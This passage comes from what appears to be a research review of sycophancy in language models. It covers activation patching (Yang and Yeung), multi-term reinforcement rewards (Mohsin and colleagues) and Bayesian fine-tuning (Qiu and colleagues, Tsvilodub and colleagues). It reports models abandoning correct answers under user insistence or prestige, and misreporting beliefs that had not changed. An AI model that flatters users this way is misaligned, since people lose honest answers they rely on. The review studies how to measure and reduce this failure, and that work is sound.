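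The model's accuracy fell to 43 percent when it was given frequencies such as "correct on about 3 of 4 comparable cases". Caution about so small a sample can't explain the drop, because a model that never changed its answer would still score 58 percent on the full grid. Unless the frequency test used a very different mix of problems, the model must have changed many answers it should have kept, or written reports that the program couldn't read.

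Training improved how the model handled prestige, but unevenly. When a senior expert with an audited accuracy of 50 percent disagreed with it, the trained model kept its answer in 85 percent of cases, up from 44 percent before training. It was still too reluctant to follow an anonymous commenter whose audited accuracy was 90 percent.

The trained model failed worst when a source's claim about its own accuracy contradicted an independent audit. The model's action matched the audit, as it should have, only 25 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent before training. Training had therefore made the model easier to fool, because a source could sway it by exaggerating its own accuracy. When Yang and Yeung put the audit last, closest to the decision, the match rate rose to 56 percent, but the model's changes were no longer clearly related to reliability.

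The training set contained no conflicts between audits and claims, so training never taught the model which to rely on. The same gap left the earlier models unable to reject a null source. Adding such conflicts would probably fix this failure, as Yang and Yeung suggest, but someone would have to foresee every other way a source might mislead.

### Copying activity from a run without pressure

In *Resist and Update* (July 2026), Yang and Yeung tried to correct models without training them, by altering their internal activity while they answered. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The paper looks for the point at which the activations determine the answer.

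The researchers ran Qwen2.5-7B on two problems with opposite answers and copied the activations at the point of decision from one run into the other. The model then gave the copied run's answer 95 percent of the time. Copying from a run with the same answer changed the result only 3 percent of the time. The effect appeared abruptly at layer 24 of 28, and 16 directions in activation space accounted for most of it.

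To remove the effect of pressure, Yang and Yeung run the model twice. The reference run uses a version of the prompt that keeps all the genuine evidence but leaves out the user's insistence, prestige or change of style. The other run uses the full prompt, but the researchers replace the model's activations at layers 24 to 27 with those from the reference run before the model completes its answer.

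| Method | Resist | Update | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.28 | 0.88 | 300 |
| Adding one fixed direction to the activations | 0.53 | 0.57 | 40 |
| Two passes, all activations in layers 24 to 27 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 300 |
| Two passes, only the 16 directions | 0.88 | 0.90 | 300 |
| One pass with a small trained module | 0.73 | 0.97 | 50 |

Methods with a single strength setting performed poorly because they weakened the model's response to both pressure and evidence. One such method, which adjusted output probabilities instead of activations, stopped all the unwarranted changes. But as its strength increased, the error in the model's confidence after genuine new evidence grew from 0.026 to 0.17.

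### Why the two-pass score is an upper bound

The perfect resist score follows almost directly from the design. The score measures how often the model gives the same answer as it did without pressure, and the intervention copies the late activations from a run without pressure. Simply reporting the answer from that run would give the same score. The experiment shows that the last few layers carry the answer, but not that the model has learned to recognise pressure.

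Someone also has to write the reference prompt, which means deciding which parts of the message are pressure and which are evidence. That is easy when a program generated the message from separate pieces, but much harder when a user writes "I've run this plant for twenty years and that valve never sticks", which is both an appeal to authority and a report of experience. Yang and Yeung accept this limit and call the two-pass score an upper bound that holds only when such a reference can be written.

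The one-pass version needs no reference when it answers, so its scores are better evidence of what a deployed model might do. It scored 0.73 for resisting on 50 problems, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.60 to 0.84. A simpler module that only learned to imitate the reference activations scored 0.48 for resisting and 0.82 for updating.

The one-pass result gives some support to the claim that models under pressure misreport a belief that hasn't changed, since the module recovers the original answer in most cases from the pressured run alone. However, the cues are still in the prompt, so the module may be using information about them rather than a belief the model had already formed. The two-pass result can't support the claim, because the restored answer comes from a different run.

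When a source's record of past answers contradicted a label calling it "reliable" or "unreliable", the altered model followed the record, scoring 0.90 for resisting and 0.96 for updating. This looks better than the later result for the DPO-trained model, which followed a source's claim over an audit. The two tests differ, though, because a label is easier to distrust than a precise figure, and the altered model was helped by a reference run.

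### Transfer to SycophancyEval

Yang and Yeung then tested the intervention on 300 multiple-choice questions from SycophancyEval with each of three models, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They reused the layers they had found with the urn-like witness problems. Insistence changed 58 to 90 percent of the models' answers without the intervention and none with it.

The reference run nearly guarantees that result, so the controls are more informative. Activations copied from the reference run of a different question gave resist scores of only 0.33 to 0.38, so the copied activations carry the answer to a particular question rather than a general resistance. The researchers also found 16 directions using half of the questions, and these directions gave resist scores of 0.79 to 0.95 on the other half.

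The intervention also made the models accept reliable corrections more often while the user pushed a different wrong answer. Acceptance rose from 0.62 to 0.84 for Qwen, from 0.57 to 0.68 for Mistral and from 0.73 to 0.87 for Llama. The intervention imports the answer from a run without the user's pressure, so the remaining errors are probably cases where the model failed to use the correction at all. Mistral had particular trouble with corrections that were full worked solutions. It accepted 18 percent of them without the intervention and 37 percent with it, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

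### Rewarding several behaviours separately

In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) train a model to distinguish pressure from evidence without any stated reliabilities. For each of 800 questions, they wrote two passages of evidence that support opposite conclusions. A user then asserts one of the conclusions as a student, an experienced professional or a Nobel laureate. The model should follow the passage, whoever the user is.

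They use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes four responses to a prompt and training strengthens those with above-average rewards. The reward for a factual question has five terms:

$$R=\alpha R_q+\beta R_c+\gamma R_p+\varepsilon R_{pos}-\delta R_g$$

$R_p$ rewards a response that doesn't contradict the answer the model gave to the same passage without pressure, and $R_c$ rewards one that follows from that answer. $R_{pos}$ rewards agreeing with the passage when it contradicts the user, and $R_g$ penalizes hedging and echoing the user. $R_q$ is meant to reward factual correctness, but it has the same formula as $R_c$. Most of the scores come from a small language model that checks whether one text supports or contradicts another.

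All five terms therefore score the model against its own answer or the user's opinion, not a calculated posterior. If the model misread the passage before any pressure, training rewards it for repeating the mistake.

The effects were consistent but modest. Averaged over seven models, the share of responses that kept their stance under pressure rose from 96.1 to 97.2 percent on factual questions and from 94.2 to 96.6 percent on matters of opinion. On SycophancyEval, prompts that suggested a wrong answer swayed five models 16 or 17 percentage points less often after training. The training included no such prompts, so the improvement did transfer, but they still swayed the models 53 to 64 percent of the time.

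Before the reinforcement learning, Mohsin and colleagues trained each model to imitate the answers it gave when it was not under pressure. This imitation step alone made Llama-3.1-8B easier to sway. When pressured by the Nobel laureate, the model kept its stance on matters of opinion 89 percent of the time originally, 74 percent after imitation and 95 percent after reinforcement learning. The imitation examples contained no pressure, so they could hardly have taught the model to resist it.

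Other results in the paper are harder to use. In the main text, a high "context faithfulness score" is considered good, but under the definition in an appendix, a high score means the model is ignoring the evidence. The reported rise in the score could therefore be an improvement or a decline. On the same part of SycophancyEval, Mohsin and colleagues found that asking "Are you sure?" never changed the untrained Llama-3.1-8B's answers, while Yang and Yeung reported that pressure changed 90 percent of them. The two teams must have worded the challenge or counted the answers very differently, so their improvements aren't comparable.

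This training also has the gap that Yang and Yeung identified. In the examples, the evidence always comes as a written passage, and a person's assertion never deserves any weight, even when a laureate is speaking about her own field. A model would therefore not learn from them when to believe someone.

### Learning from a Bayesian model's guesses

The training examples can also come from a program that calculates the posterior. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Communications* in 2026) does this with a simulated traveller who has hidden preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the traveller chose. Because there are only 624 possible travellers, a program can calculate the exact posterior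 after each round.

The researchers trained one copy of each model to imitate an assistant that always recommends the flight the traveller will choose. They trained another copy to imitate the Bayesian program, which is often wrong in the early rounds. Each cell below gives the final accuracy, in percent, of the untrained model, the copy trained on correct answers and the copy trained on Bayesian guesses. The researchers did not train any of the models on hotels or shopping.

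| Model | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37, 61, 76 | 37, 53, 66 | 54, 61, 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38, 62, 75 | 41, 56, 65 | 59, 63, 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37, 53, 68 | 36, 48, 59 | 43, 66, 69 |

The Bayesian program reached 81 percent accuracy on flights, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. Models learn better from its recommendations than from the correct answers, even though the program is sometimes wrong. Suppose the evidence so far makes the three flights 50, 30 and 20 percent likely to be correct. The program always recommends the first flight, but that flight is correct in only half of the examples with this evidence. The correct answers depend partly on facts that the evidence doesn't reveal, so a model trained on them needs many examples to find the pattern.

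With unlimited data, a model trained on correct answers would also learn the right probabilities. If the true probabilities are $P_j$ and the model assigns $q_j$, its average training loss is $-\sum_j P_j\ln q_j$, which is smallest when $q_j=P_j$. Qiu and colleagues used ten conversations per traveller, or 6,240 in all, and the advantage of training on Bayesian guesses over correct answers might shrink with more conversations.

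They also tried preference training on flights and got results similar to those from imitation. This is evidence against Yang and Yeung's conclusion that a model needs preference training to learn such a skill. The format may explain the difference. A flight recommendation is a short sentence in which only the number matters, whereas a witness report also contains a confidence and a caveat. The imitation loss is spread over every token of the report, but a preference loss depends only on what differs between the better and worse versions.

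Five hundred people also played the traveller. Unlike the untrained models, the trained ones improved from round to round. But the untrained models started well because people's tastes are predictable (most prefer cheap flights), and only some of the trained models overtook them. The trained models did beat the Bayesian program, which assumed that people's choices were perfectly consistent with their preferences.

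Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, found much less transfer. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate a Bayesian program that chooses its own questions. A version that also learned to write down the program's current beliefs before each move went from solving no hidden-circuit puzzles to solving 93 percent, and from 32 guesses to 3.4 in a word game. But when they left one kind of task out of the training, the model gained little on that task.

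The two results are compatible. Qiu and colleagues' hotel and shopping tasks have nearly the same form as their flight task, since in all three a model infers a customer's taste from a series of choices, whereas a circuit puzzle and a word game have little in common besides Bayes' rule. Training on a Bayesian program seems to teach a model to handle one kind of evidence, and this skill transfers more easily to new subjects than to new kinds of problem.

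### Beliefs inside the trained models

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, examined what training had changed in Qiu and colleagues' models, concentrating on Gemma 2 9B. The copy trained on Bayesian guesses made the same recommendation as the Bayesian program 84 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the copy trained on correct answers.

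They then trained probes, simple formulas that estimate the Bayesian program's beliefs about the traveller from a model's activations. The average KL divergence between the probes' estimates and the program's beliefs was 0.25 for the Bayesian copy and 0.40 for the other. Treating every preference as equally likely gave about 0.6 to 0.8.

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Tsvilodub and colleagues also changed the model's beliefs. They inserted activations typical of a traveller with a strong preference, such as for low prices, and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and otherwise stayed the same. The Bayesian copy was right 77 percent of the time on this balanced measure, and the other copy 52 percent. They chose the layers and tokens to suit the Bayesian copy, which may explain some of the difference.

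In another test, a program calculated the best flight from the beliefs that the probes had found. Agreement with the Bayesian program rose only from 84 to 86 percent for the Bayesian copy, but from 69 to 78 percent for the other. The Bayesian copy uses its beliefs well, so most of its remaining errors come from the beliefs. The other copy has worse beliefs and uses them less well.

The results on certainty are less reassuring. The Bayesian copy gave its chosen flight an average token probability of 0.74, while the program's probabilities for its choices averaged 0.46. This gap may not be overconfidence, because the copy learned to name the best flight, and a perfect imitator would name it with certainty. But when some of the traveller's choices were random, the beliefs recovered by the probes were also too certain. Tsvilodub and colleagues suspect that the probes caused this, since they had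 been fitted only to consistent travellers. The models had also learned only from consistent travellers, so they may not have learned to give less weight to an unreliable traveller's choices.

### Weighing a source or reading a number

The flight models learn from a person's choices, while Mohsin and colleagues' models learn to ignore a person's assertions. Only the threshold training requires a model to judge how far to believe someone, and in its examples the source's own testimony usually gives the answer as a number. A model could do well by comparing that number with the strength of the cues, without learning what makes a source reliable.

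The failures fit this description, because a model that understood reliability would recognise it in the phrase "3 of 4 cases" and would trust an auditor over the person audited. However, the trained Qwen model kept its answer against about 90 percent of unreliable sources described in wordings it hadn't seen, including purely verbal ones. This is weaker evidence of understanding than it looks, because the model already leaned towards keeping its answer, and a model that never changed its answer would be right about every unreliable source.

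The training may also target the easier half of the problem. Most frontier models in Arnold and colleagues' urn game could already combine a report with their own evidence, but their estimates of the reporter's reliability differed. Teaching a small model to compare $r$ with $p$ doesn't address the difficulty of estimating reliability.

A fair test would train a model on stated percentages, then give it sources whose reliability it had to infer from evidence such as twenty past forecasts, an audit that contradicts the source's claim, or a record of being wrong more often than right. The reference posterior would still be calculable. If the model's switching threshold followed the reliability implied by the evidence, the training would have taught it something about weighing sources.
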